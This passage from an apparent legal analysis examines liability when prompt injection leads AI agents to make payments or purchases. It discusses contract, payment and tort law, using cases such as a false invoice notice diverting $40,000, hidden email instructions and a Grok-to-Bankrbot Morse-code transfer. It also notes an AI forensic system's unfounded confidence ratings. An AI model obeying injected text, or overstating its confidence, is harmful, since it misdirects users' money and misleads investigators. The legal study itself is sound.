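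Mahale treats this right as in force since 2 August 2026, and the dates in the regulation support that reading. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. An amended Article 111 also exempts most systems already in use when those rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A deployer could therefore argue that the right has little or no practical effect before December 2027, and perhaps none afterwards for an older system. An applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other provisions but not Article 86, and the text doesn't clearly settle the dispute.

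The same uncertainty affects Article 73, which requires providers to investigate serious incidents involving high-risk systems. Until they have informed the authorities, providers also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. If Article 73 applies, it would preserve evidence better than Article 86 does, but it doesn't specify what the provider should have logged before the incident.

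### A false claim of having been hijacked

A company that regrets a purchase has a reason to claim that hostile text hijacked its agent. Criminal courts have dealt with a similar claim, the *trojan horse defence*, in which the defendant accepts that their computer carried out the act but blames a hidden program that someone else controlled.

In October 2003 a London jury acquitted Aaron Caffrey, a British teenager accused of an attack that disrupted computers at the Port of Houston. Both sides agreed that the attack had come from his computer. The prosecution's expert found no trace of a trojan, but Caffrey argued that one could have erased itself. The jury gave no reasons, so the verdict establishes only that the prosecution had failed to remove reasonable doubt, not that there was a trojan.

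A lack of traces is evidence against a hijacking only if a hijacking would probably have left some. Let *p* be the probability of a hijacking before anyone examines the log, and *t* the chance that a hijacking would leave a detectable trace. If the examination finds none, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *t*) / [*p*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose *p*, the probability that the agent was hijacked, is 50% before anyone checks the log. Finding no sign of hijacking lowers it to about 9% if the log is detailed enough to reveal 90% of hijackings, but only to about 44% if the log would reveal 20%.

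Agents offer better evidence than Caffrey's computer did, provided that someone keeps a complete log of their inputs that the agents can't edit. Hostile text has to enter through something the agent reads, so the log should contain it, and the text can't cause its own deletion. But a false notice of new bank details may contain no commands, so an investigator should check whether the claims in the inputs are true as well as searching for instructions.

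Finding a hostile message doesn't prove the company's claim that the message caused the agent's purchase. Someone could have added it to the mailbox after the purchase, which is why an outsider needs to have received a hash of the log at the time. A genuine attack may also have had no effect. If the agent makes the same purchase in replays without the message, the company's explanation is weak.

Caffrey benefited from the prosecution's burden of proof, but a company disputing a payment may not have that advantage. If the company alone controlled the logs and kept almost none, a civil court could reasonably count the missing records against it. Otherwise companies would gain by recording as little as possible. EU product-liability law already uses presumptions in some cases where evidence is missing.

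### Machine-generated evidence in court

A party that offers an agent's log in court has to show that it is genuine. In US federal courts, Rule 901 allows a witness to do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Under Rule 902, a qualified person can often certify an electronic record in writing, and can use a hash to certify that a copy matches the original. These rules work well for a log of tool calls, but an agent's explanation of its own action can be false even if the log records it word for word.

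US courts have generally held that output a machine produces without human input is not hearsay, because no person made the statement, but that does not establish that the output is reliable. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published for comment a draft Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. Under the rule-making timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

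English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The presumption drew heavy criticism after the Post Office used records from its faulty Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of branch operators, and in January 2025 the government asked for views on reforming it. The presumption is also poorly suited to cases where another system's output caused an agent's action. An agent that follows planted text may have no fault in the ordinary sense, so evidence that the software was working properly would do little to show whether anyone had authorized a payment the agent made.

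The Cline investigation shows that the confidence ratings in an AI-written forensic report can be unreliable. Bargury used an AI system to gather and assess the evidence, and *Claude Code transcript* preserves some of its drafts. One draft wrongly linked the attacker's account to Khan with medium confidence. After Khan denied this, the system concluded with high confidence that the account was not his, citing only his denial. The final report had better evidence for separating Khan from the attacker, including the attacker's use of a different data-collection address. A court should judge such a report by its underlying evidence, because the system's confidence ratings came from no tested method and have no known error rate.

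## Whose act it is in contract and payment law

Suppose a court accepts that the attacker's message caused the company's $40,000 to go to the wrong account. It must still decide whether the payment counts as the company's own act. *Legal attribution* means treating an action as a particular person's act, so that it binds them. It can bind someone who neither caused the action nor wanted it. If one partner in a firm orders ordinary supplies against the others' wishes, the contract usually binds all of them, unless the seller knew that the partner who placed the order had no authority. The rule protects sellers, who can't see what partners have agreed in private.

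A merchant or bank that receives an order from an AI agent is in a similar position, because it can't see what the agent read or what the agent's user wanted. How much protection it gets depends on the kind of transaction and on what it knew.

### The UNCITRAL model law

UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. The text and its official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) cover computer systems that form or perform contracts without needing human review, including systems that don't always respond the same way to the same input.

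Article 7 sets out how to attribute such a system's action:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, that procedure decides. It may be in their contract or in the rules of a platform they both joined.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

Nobody can escape attribution just because the outcome was unexpected. According to the guide, the second rule should attribute the action to the person with the strongest link to it, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the system's individual operations.

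These factors conflict when an agent follows an attacker's text. In the invoice case, the company deployed the agent and controlled its settings, but the attacker got the money. The company could argue that it used the agent only to pay suppliers, so the attacker used it "for that purpose". But the guide deals with interference by third parties under Article 8, which applies only once the law has attributed an action to a party. The drafters evidently expected Article 7 to attribute the action to the company first.

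Attribution in this sense identifies a person behind the system's output, so nobody can treat the system itself as the contracting party. It does not settle who pays, because the company could still rely on the law of mistake or fraud, or claim against the firm that supplied the agent.

### When the other side can't rely on an order

Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the model law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, one party can't rely on an action by the other's system if two conditions hold:

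- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Suppose a small company tells an agent to buy three office chairs, and injected text makes it order more. The result depends largely on the seller:

| Who wrote the text | The order | Can the seller rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The seller | 30 chairs | Probably not, because the seller knew the order was not what the company expected |
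| A stranger | 30 chairs | Probably, because nothing warned the seller |
| A stranger | 3,000 chairs | Probably not, if the seller should have seen that the order made no sense |

A seller who wrote the injection could still dispute the first condition by arguing that prompt injection is a familiar risk, so any company should expect its agent to place some injected orders. But the condition concerns the particular action, and a company can expect attacks in general and still have no reason to expect an order for 30 chairs. UNCITRAL also explains both conditions in terms of reasonable expectations and fair dealing, and it would hardly be fair to let a seller profit because its own trick was common.

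Smaller deceptions may fall outside Article 8. During the drafting, delegates described an action as unexpected if the party would have refused the contract or accepted it only on fundamentally different terms. A false claim that leads an agent to buy a $90 product instead of a $60 one might not meet that standard, even if the seller wrote the claim. The buyer would then have to rely on the ordinary law of misrepresentation, which Article 8 leaves in place.

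### Tools and agents in US law

US electronic-transactions law treats an "electronic agent" as a tool of the person who uses it, rather than an agent in the usual legal sense. This description comes from the official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (1999). Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Proskauer, reports that every state except New York has adopted UETA.

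Massachusetts law (Section 14, *Automated transactions; contracts*) lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that shopping agents can probably bind their users in this way.

Under UETA, a party can argue that a stranger interfered. The comments suggest that a company accused of placing an order might claim that a hacker placed it, and that the seller could rebut this with proof from a security procedure. But such proof, like a valid signature, doesn't rebut a claim that hostile text led the company's own agent to place the order.

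The drafters wrote their rule for machines that follow preset programming, but they noted that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The federal E-SIGN Act leaves a similar gap. It protects contracts made by electronic agents if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" but, as TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word* points out, doesn't define what makes an action attributable.

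Section 10(2) of UETA lets an individual undo an error if the electronic agent gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The official comments limit this right to human errors made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website. If the buyer's own agent makes the error, the parties have to turn to their contract and the general law of mistake. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the section more broadly, as a right of customers to reverse transactions made through AI agents.

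For human agents, the law relies on two kinds of authority:

- An agent has *actual authority* if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the action.
- An agent has *apparent authority* if the other side reasonably believes that the agent is authorized, because of something the principal said or did.

Suppose a company gives a clerk the title of purchasing manager but privately tells the clerk to spend no more than $500. The clerk has no actual authority to place a $5,000 order, but the order will probably bind the company if the seller knew the clerk's title but not the limit.

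Courts can apply these ideas to software only by analogy to human agents, because US agency law reserves the word "agent" for persons. A human clerk who received the attacker's notice of new bank details might reasonably believe that the company wanted the money sent there, which would support actual authority. If the clerk ignored obvious warnings, the company would have a better case that it had not authorized the payment, but it had still given the clerk apparent power to pay any account. A seller who planted the false information could not rely on apparent authority, because it could not reasonably believe that the buyer wanted the result.

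### Mistake in *Quoine v B2C2*

Contract law also lets a party out of a contract because of some mistakes. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered how this works when software makes the contract. On 19 April 2017, failures at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left few offers on its platform. Quoine's software then closed some customers' positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether at the best available price. The sell orders it found came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program asked for about 10 bitcoin per ether when offers ran out. TinyFish puts that at roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

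Singapore law recognises two forms of *unilateral mistake*, where only one side is mistaken. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of law, a court can set the contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably.

No human on either side knew about the trades as they happened, so the majority examined what B2C2's programmer knew, from the time he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the offer, and whether he meant to take advantage of that mistake. They answered no to both questions because he had chosen the price mainly to protect his firm in unusual conditions. They also found that the customers had been mistaken about how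 the platform would work, not about the price term, and they upheld the trades.

The majority considered a hypothetical similar to a prompt injection by a third party. If B tells A a falsehood, and A accepts an offer from C because of it, A's mistake does not undo the contract with C if C knew nothing about the falsehood. By the same reasoning, an innocent seller could hold a company to an ordinary order that its AI agent placed because of someone else's false text.

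A seller that wrote the false text plainly knew of the mistake and meant to exploit it. But a claim that a cheaper product is out of stock concerns the circumstances of the sale, not a term of the contract. Under the English cases that the majority followed, a mistake about those circumstances leaves the contract binding even if the other side knows about it, unless there was fraud or deceit. The buyer should therefore plead misrepresentation. The seller might answer that it deceived nobody, since no human read the text. But if the seller relies on the agent's order as the buyer's own act, there is a good argument that text the agent reads should count as a statement to the buyer.

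Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a person would have thought on learning of the trades. Anyone would have seen at once that something had gone seriously wrong, and B2C2's message the next morning reported a "major Quoine database breakdown". He would have let Quoine undo the trades because no innocent third party had since acquired rights. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote. His disagreement with the majority would matter if a hijacked agent ordered 3,000 chairs and the seller's software accepted before anyone noticed. The obvious absurdity of the order could be enough for relief under Mance's approach, but under the majority's the buyer would need to show what the people behind the seller's software knew beforehand.

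The majority's method also relies on the programs being *deterministic*, meaning that they always give the same output for the same input. This lets a court treat the programmer's knowledge as knowledge of the trade. The developer of a language model knows much less about any particular purchase. A court could instead examine what the deployer told the agent to do and what whoever wrote the injected text meant it to do. If a seller wrote that text, the seller's knowledge may be easier to prove than that of B2C2's programmer was.

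### US payment rules and the $40,000 transfer

Contract law decides what a buyer and seller owe each other. Separate rules decide whether a bank or card issuer can make its customer bear a payment:

| Rules | Main coverage | When the payment binds the customer |
|---|---|---|
| UCC Article 4A | Business payment orders and wire transfers | The customer authorized the order, or the bank properly followed an agreed security procedure |
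| Regulation E | Electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts | The consumer made the transfer, or someone with actual authority or access from the consumer did |
| Regulation Z | Consumer credit cards | The person who made the payment had actual, implied or apparent authority |

*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an article by the law firm Goodwin, calls disputes between users and their banks "largely settled". It argues that a user who hands credentials to a third party, human or AI, is generally responsible for the result. This is convincing for most business transfers but less so for consumer transfers.

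Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code applies to the $40,000 transfer. *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (New York State Senate, 2025) gives the New York version. A payment order binds the company if the company authorized it or if agency law makes it binding. The bank would point out that the company set up its software to send such orders, and that a deceived human clerk could have bound it too. The company would reply that it authorized a payment only to the supplier.

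The bank can win even if the company is right about that. If the two had agreed on a security procedure, the order counts as the company's "whether or not authorized", provided that:

- the procedure was a commercially reasonable protection against unauthorized orders;
- the bank acted in good faith and followed the procedure;
- the bank obeyed any agreed restrictions and the customer's instructions on which orders to accept.

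A court judges whether a security procedure is reasonable by considering the customer's wishes, its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and the procedures that similar customers and banks use. A valid signature from the company's key would normally satisfy a signature-based procedure.

The company has one more way to avoid liability for the order, set out in New York State Senate's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*. Whether or not it was at fault, the company must prove that nobody it had entrusted with payment orders or the security procedure caused the order, "directly or indirectly", and that the order did not come from someone who gained access to its transmitting facilities or who took information that helped to breach the procedure from a source the company controlled.

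The more strongly the company argues that the attacker took control of its agent, the more he looks like someone who gained access to its transmitting facilities. If the company says instead that he only sent an email, the bank can argue that the employee who connected the agent to the signing key indirectly caused the order. A court might read "indirectly" more narrowly, but the company has the burden of proof, so the bank will probably keep the payment.

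The supplier's name on the order may not help either. Another section of Article 4A generally lets the bank that receives the money rely on the account number if it doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people. For the company to be bound by such a payment, its own bank must have told it that this could happen, which banks commonly do in their account agreements.

The company's best protection is an instruction given in advance. If it had told its bank in writing to pay only accounts in its supplier register, and the bank had paid another account, the bank could not rely on the security procedure. New York has accepted an electronic record of such an instruction since June 2026. The bank doesn't have to follow an instruction that conflicts with its agreement with the company or arrives too late to act on, so the company should have the bank accept the restriction first.

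### Who initiates a hijacked consumer payment?

Suppose a consumer gives an agent access to a personal bank account. In one case, the consumer asks the agent to pay a plumber $400, and a false notice causes the agent to send the money to a thief instead. In another, the consumer asks only for a summary of the day's email, and a hidden instruction in one message causes the agent to send $400 to the thief.

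The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* define an unauthorized transfer under Regulation E as one initiated by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A consumer who reports such a transfer promptly usually loses no more than $50.

An exception applies when the consumer gave someone an *access device*, which *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation E*, if the consumer lets someone make transfers and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers.

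Goodwin applies this exception to AI agents, so the consumer would lose $400 in both versions. But the commentary describes "a person", such as a family member or co-worker, and software is not a person. The argument is stronger if a company runs the agent and holds the consumer's login, because that company could be the person who received access. It is weaker for a program on the consumer's own computer. If the program is merely the consumer's tool, nobody exceeded any authority, and the bank would have to argue that the consumer initiated the transfer through the tool.

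The consumer can argue instead that the thief initiated the transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gives the example of a fraudster who hacks into a consumer's phone and sends money using a mobile wallet that the consumer set up with their own debit card. The transfer is unauthorized, even though the wallet was the consumer's and worked as designed. A thief who uses a hidden instruction to make an agent send money could likewise be operating the consumer's software.

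The bank can reasonably answer that the fraudster in that example chose the payment and ordered it from inside the consumer's phone, whereas someone who sends an email doesn't control what an agent does with it. If the agent could have ignored the email, perhaps the agent made the transfer and the thief only persuaded it to.

In the version of the example where the consumer asked only for a summary, the decision to pay, the amount and the recipient all came from the hidden instruction. The thief can plausibly be treated as the person who initiated that transfer, because nobody else decided to make one. In the version where the consumer asked to pay the plumber, the false notice changed only where the money went. The consumer had already started a $400 payment, so it is much harder to say that the thief initiated it. The premise that a hijacked agent merely "exceeds authority" therefore fits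 a misdirected payment better than one the thief invented.

Regulation E doesn't settle how to classify the invented payment. If it is unauthorized, a bank can't refuse a refund on the grounds that the consumer was careless to use an agent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains that negligence doesn't increase the consumer's liability and that a contract can't waive these rights.

### Credit cards, network rules and guarantees

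Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, has a broader test in one respect, because a payment can bind the cardholder through apparent as well as actual authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions, since the cardholder gave it the card. The same doubt arises as under Regulation E if a stranger's hidden instruction determined the whole purchase, because the cardholder did nothing to make that stranger look authorized. A merchant that wrote the instruction has an even weaker claim, because it knew the cardholder had not asked for the purchase.

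Whether or not the agent had authority, cardholders can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in practice, and that a cardholder who dislikes the agent's choice has a reason to describe the purchase as a failed delivery.

Card networks added their own requirements in 2026. Goodwin reports that Visa requires companies offering agent payments to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match what the user delegated and keep records of each transaction. A company that complies will probably avoid the network's penalties, but users can still sue it for breaking its contract or exceeding their instructions. The records should make those disputes easier to decide.

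American Express went further by promising to cover some losses. It announced the protection in April 2026, when few people were yet using agents to buy things, according to Fortune (2026). American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as a future benefit for US cards. The agent must be registered and must send American Express a statement of intent that the cardholder has authenticated. If the purchase deviates from that statement, the cardholder can claim the full price and other reasonable charges after first trying to return it.

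A cardholder could get compensation under these terms without anyone deciding whose act the purchase was. If injected text made an agent buy a camera when the cardholder had approved only shoes, the purchase would deviate from the approved intent whether the cause was an attack or a mistake. But if a false claim steered the agent to a $90 product within a $100 budget, the promise would not cover the purchase unless the intent also included a checkable condition, such as the lowest price. American Express warns that it may reject claims based on words like "best" or "really nice". The promise also would not help if merchant text had already persuaded the user to approve a higher limit, as in Aviv and colleagues' camera test.

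### People tricked into making genuine payments

Banks faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. In *authorized push payment fraud*, a fraudster persuades someone to send money from their own account. The bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer, but the customer gave it because they were deceived.

The UK Supreme Court ruled on such a case in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* in July 2023. In 2018 a fraudster convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an investigation and needed to move their savings to safe accounts. She told Barclays to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates in two payments. She later argued that the bank should have refused, because it had reason to suspect fraud.

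The court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out its customer's valid instructions, and that it has no general duty to question whether they are wise. It used agency law to explain earlier cases that had required banks to stop suspicious payments ordered by a company's dishonest director. A director who steals from the company has no actual authority to order the payment, and a bank with reason to suspect the theft can't rely on apparent authority. Philipp had given the order herself, so there was no agent whose authority the bank could doubt. The court left open only her claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

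A hijacked AI agent could fit either side of this distinction. If the law treats it as the company's tool, its payment order is the company's own, just as Philipp's order was her own. If the law treats it like a human agent with limited authority, a bank that sees clear warning signs may have to check before it pays. The second approach gives the company some protection without making the bank responsible for attacks it could not have noticed. However, it would help little in the invoice case unless the new account looked suspicious to the bank.

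The UK now reimburses many people in Philipp's position, whether or not their bank did anything wrong. Under rules that took effect on 7 October 2024, the sending firm refunds the victim and the receiving firm pays half the cost. The rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities, with these main limits:

- The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the sending firm may deduct up to £100.
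- The payment must go between UK accounts by Faster Payments or CHAPS, the country's main systems for bank transfers.
- The victim must claim within 13 months of the last payment.
- Firms can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. The negligence exception doesn't apply to a customer whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

In the scheme's first nine months, to June 2025, firms returned close to 90% of the money lost in covered cases, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. The scheme would not have helped Philipp, whose money went abroad.

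The equal split gives both firms a reason to prevent fraud. The sending firm may notice an unusual payment, and the receiving firm may notice that a new account is collecting stolen money. The split also removes the need to decide whether the customer "really" authorized the payment. But the scheme applies only if a fraudster deceived the customer into paying. If only the customer's AI agent read the false notice, a bank could argue that nobody deceived the customer. It could also argue that the customer authorized the payment by giving the agent permission to make it, so the separate UK duty to refund unauthorized payments doesn't apply. If both arguments succeeded, a customer whose agent fell for a false notice could not get the money back, even though a customer who fell for the same notice in person could.

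## When a third party's interference breaks the legal chain of causation

If the company has to bear the $40,000 loss, it may look for someone other than the bank to sue. Suppose it had hired a software firm to set up and run its purchasing agent, which makes the firm the deployer. The company says the firm was careless to give the agent a key that could pay any account when the agent relied on outside email for account numbers. The firm replies that a criminal stole the money.

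In its reply, the firm treats the criminal's message as an *intervening act*, a later act by someone else that contributes to the harm and may relieve an earlier wrongdoer of liability.

### How the law narrows the list of causes

A US negligence claim needs more than but-for causation. The supplier's genuine invoice was also a but-for cause of the theft, but nobody would sue the supplier for sending it. For the firm to be liable, it must also have owed the company a duty of care and breached it by acting unreasonably, and the loss must be closely enough connected to the breach. Lawyers call this last requirement *proximate cause* or *scope of liability*.

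Intervening acts usually matter at that last stage, but they can also affect whether there was a breach. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the Texas Law Review, explains why with a formula from the judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is its size. Suppose one notice of new bank details in 1,000 is false and would cost the company $40,000. The expected loss is $40 per notice, so it would be careless to skip a check that costs $5. If only one notice in 100,000 were false, the expected loss would be 40 cents and skipping the check would be reasonable.

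The kind of loss also matters, because US negligence law protects people's bodies and property more readily than their money. Courts often reject claims between strangers for purely financial loss. The company is in a better position because it has a contract with the firm. A holder of DRB tokens who lost money when the Grok attacker's sale moved the price would find a claim against Bankr much harder to win.

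### Causing, persuading and providing an opportunity

In *Causation in the Law*, first published in 1959, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that courts largely follow ordinary ways of thinking about causes. They distinguished three ways in which one person's act can lead to harm:

- **Causing an event:** someone lights a fire and it burns down a house.
- **Giving another person a reason to act:** someone lies to a clerk, who then hands over the money.
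- **Providing an opportunity:** someone leaves a door unlocked and a thief walks in.

A prompt injection is hard to classify as either causing an event or persuading a person. The agent is a machine, so the attacker seems to cause an event, like a burglar who opens an electronic lock with a forged signal. But the message works through its meaning, and the same words might have persuaded a human clerk. The criminal lawyer Glanville Williams wrote that urging a person to act does not cause the act the way putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil, because the person still chooses. An AI agent probably does not choose in the sense Williams had in mind.

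The choice between those two descriptions makes little difference to the attacker's own liability. Hart and Honoré held that a later act breaks the chain of causation if it is free, deliberate and informed. A clerk who pays a thief because of a false notice hasn't made an informed choice, so the theft is still the thief's doing. The same reasoning applies to a deceived AI agent, even if it is more like a clerk than a lock.

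The software firm fits the third description because it gave the attacker an opportunity without wanting the theft or persuading anyone to commit it. The attacker's act was free, deliberate and informed, so under Hart and Honoré's general principle the loss would normally be the attacker's doing alone. However, they accepted that people can be liable for providing an opportunity they should have guarded against.

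*Common-sense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) reports that experimental evidence supports Hart and Honoré's two main principles about how people ordinarily pick out causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton admires some features of their model but considers it unacceptable as it stands. Even if the model describes ordinary judgement well, a court can have good reasons to depart from it, for example to make firms take precautions.

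### Acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has a doctrine, *innocent agency*, for people who commit crimes through someone who doesn't know what is going on. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine for her baby. The nurse thought the baby didn't need it and left it on a mantelpiece, where a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder, treating the five-year-old as an innocent agent and the mother as the killer.

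The case closely resembles an induced action. The attacker supplies something harmful under a false description, and an intermediary that doesn't understand the plan delivers it. The mother neither controlled the child nor planned for the child to be involved, so an attacker can't escape responsibility just because the text reached the acting agent by an unexpected route.

The doctrine was made for human intermediaries, however, and courts probably don't need it for an AI agent, which isn't a person who could be guilty or innocent. Someone who steals a parcel with a remote-controlled drone has stolen it themselves, and a court could treat an attacker who steers a company's agent in the same way. On a related question, English courts once doubted that anyone could deceive a machine, but under the Fraud Act 2006 a false statement submitted to a system that receives communications can count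 as fraud even if no human reads it.

An AI agent might write in its reasoning that a message looks like an attack and then obey it. A human who did this would be an accomplice, not an innocent agent. But criminal law doesn't treat software as an offender, so the attacker would still be the one who committed the crime.

Innocent agency also requires someone with a guilty mind. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports the law professor Paul Ohm's Senate testimony that US hacking laws fit autonomous agents badly, partly because the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. An attacker who steers an agent into someone's account has that intention, but perhaps nobody does if the agent gets in through an error.

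### The deployer's defence

Treating the attacker as the thief does not excuse the software firm, because the law can hold more than one person liable for a loss. To avoid liability, the firm needs a further argument:

1. The attacker's act was free and deliberate.
2. A free and deliberate act by a third party breaks the chain between earlier carelessness and the harm.
3. The firm is therefore not liable for the stolen $40,000.

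The first premise is true in the invoice case. It would be false if the email-reading agent had miscopied a digit, since no third party would have acted. It would also be false if the supplier had sent the wrong number by mistake.

Courts once came close to accepting the second premise. The Texas Law Review note describes a case in which a railway carelessly spilled gasoline that then caught fire. The court held that the railway would not be liable if someone had lit the gasoline on purpose. In *Impress (Worcester) Ltd v Rees*, an English case from 1971, an intruder opened an unlocked valve on an oil tank, and the court decided that the intruder, not the tank's owners, had caused the oil to enter a river.

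Most US courts now ask a different question, set out in sections 19 and 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits someone else's misconduct. Under section 34, a defendant whose carelessness combined with an independent act is liable only for harms that "result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". Together, these sections mean that an intervening act doesn't excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it risked that act.

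*Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) illustrates section 34 with a railway crossing. A train driver carelessly fails to sound the horn, and a motorist carelessly pushes a stopped car onto the track. The train driver can be liable for the collision because the horn was meant to prevent collisions. In another version, a manufacturing defect makes a car stall on the track, and a train driver with plenty of time to stop maliciously runs into it. The manufacturer escapes liability, but only because such malice is as unpredictable as a sinkhole opening under the car.

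The Texas Law Review note quotes Judge Richard Posner's examples of a hospital that fails to watch a suicidal patient and can't blame the patient's act, and a zoo that lets a tiger escape and can't blame the tiger. According to Open Casebook, the previous *Restatement* used the term "superseding causes" but reached much the same results. Colorado Supreme Court (2024) recounts a lower court's view that even a crime doesn't break the causal chain if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks.

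The company can use this rule against the firm. If the firm was careless, it was because it failed to guard against the risk that someone would send false bank details and the agent would pay money into that account. The company's case depends on that risk, so the firm can't defend itself by pointing out that an attacker sent the false details.

### The unlocked tap in *Empress Car*

The House of Lords reached a similar conclusion about a pollution offence in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept diesel in a tank in a yard that drained into a river. A barrier around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had fitted a pipe that carried diesel to a drum outside the barrier. The tap had no lock. In March 1995 an unknown person opened it, and all the diesel in the tank ran into the drum, over the yard and into the river.

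A court convicted the company of causing the pollution. The company argued that the stranger had caused it and that the company had only created a situation in which someone else could. The lower court had found that the business faced local opposition and that interference was "an ever-present possibility". The House of Lords upheld the conviction and treated *Impress* as wrongly decided.

According to InforMEA, a United Nations database of environmental law, Leonard Hoffmann, who gave the main speech, asked whether the stranger's act was an ordinary occurrence or something extraordinary. Only an extraordinary act would mean that the company had not caused the pollution. Hoffmann did not ask whether the stranger had acted freely. He also said in *Empress Car* that common-sense answers about causation "will differ according to the purpose for which the question is asked".

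By that standard, a false notice of bank details is surely an ordinary occurrence, because this kind of fraud is older than AI agents. The firm's design also resembles the tank. The company's supplier register could have contained the error, as the barrier could have contained the oil, but the firm gave the agent a way around the register.

*Empress Car* is more useful as an analogy than as authority. The pollution offence was one of strict liability, so the prosecution did not have to prove carelessness. In 2007 the House of Lords said that the case had not laid down general rules of causation, and held that a man who supplied heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when an informed adult freely injected himself and died. *Stansbie v Troman*, a 1948 English negligence case that Hoffmann cited, is closer to the software firm's position. A decorator working alone in a house left the front door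 unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and the Court of Appeal held him liable for what a thief took.

### How narrowly to describe the risk

The firm can still reply that the *Restatement* overstates what courts do. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that sections 19 and 34 amount to a recommendation, and that many cases contradict them. They point out that courts usually recognise no general duty to stop one person from harming another. A federal appeals court, for example, dismissed a claim against fertiliser makers after terrorists used fertiliser in a bomb. Goldberg and Zipursky say that courts rely on a limited set of grounds when they do hold a defendant liable for enabling someone else's wrong.

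Some courts have also kept a stronger rule for crimes. The Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) considered a case in which teenagers stole a taxi whose driver had left the key in it, then injured a pedestrian. It confirmed that an unforeseeable crime can still be a superseding cause, although a merely negligent act cannot.

This reply helps some defendants more than others. The software firm took on the job of paying the right people, much as the decorator took charge of the house. A company that only supplied the language model had no such job and may never have heard of the customer, so its position is closer to that of the fertiliser makers.

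Even a firm with a clear duty can argue about what was foreseeable. As Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains, injured people describe the risk in general terms and defendants describe the exact chain of events. The Grok transfer shows how much this can matter:

| Description of the same event | Could Bankr have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| Someone would trick Bankrbot into moving tokens | Plainly |
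| Someone would get Grok to post a request that Bankrbot obeyed | Yes, since Bankr once had a rule to prevent it |
| Someone would have Grok translate a Morse code request, with a membership token unlocking the transfer | Probably not |

Courts have sometimes accepted narrow descriptions of what had to be foreseeable. In a 1993 English pollution case, the court held that the vandalism that caused the escape was not reasonably foreseeable, despite earlier vandalism at the defendant's premises. Other courts have been more generous to claimants. In the New York case *Derdiarian v Felix*, a driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into a badly protected building site, knocking a worker into boiling liquid. The court left foreseeability to the jury, because a defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how an accident would happen.

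Abungu wants courts to use broad categories when they decide whether a developer owed a duty. They would treat it as foreseeable that an autonomous agent may injure someone through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. An injection would presumably count as misuse. Courts would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, to limit liability. The proposal covers only personal injury under US negligence law, so it would not help the company recover its $40,000 unless it were extended to financial loss.

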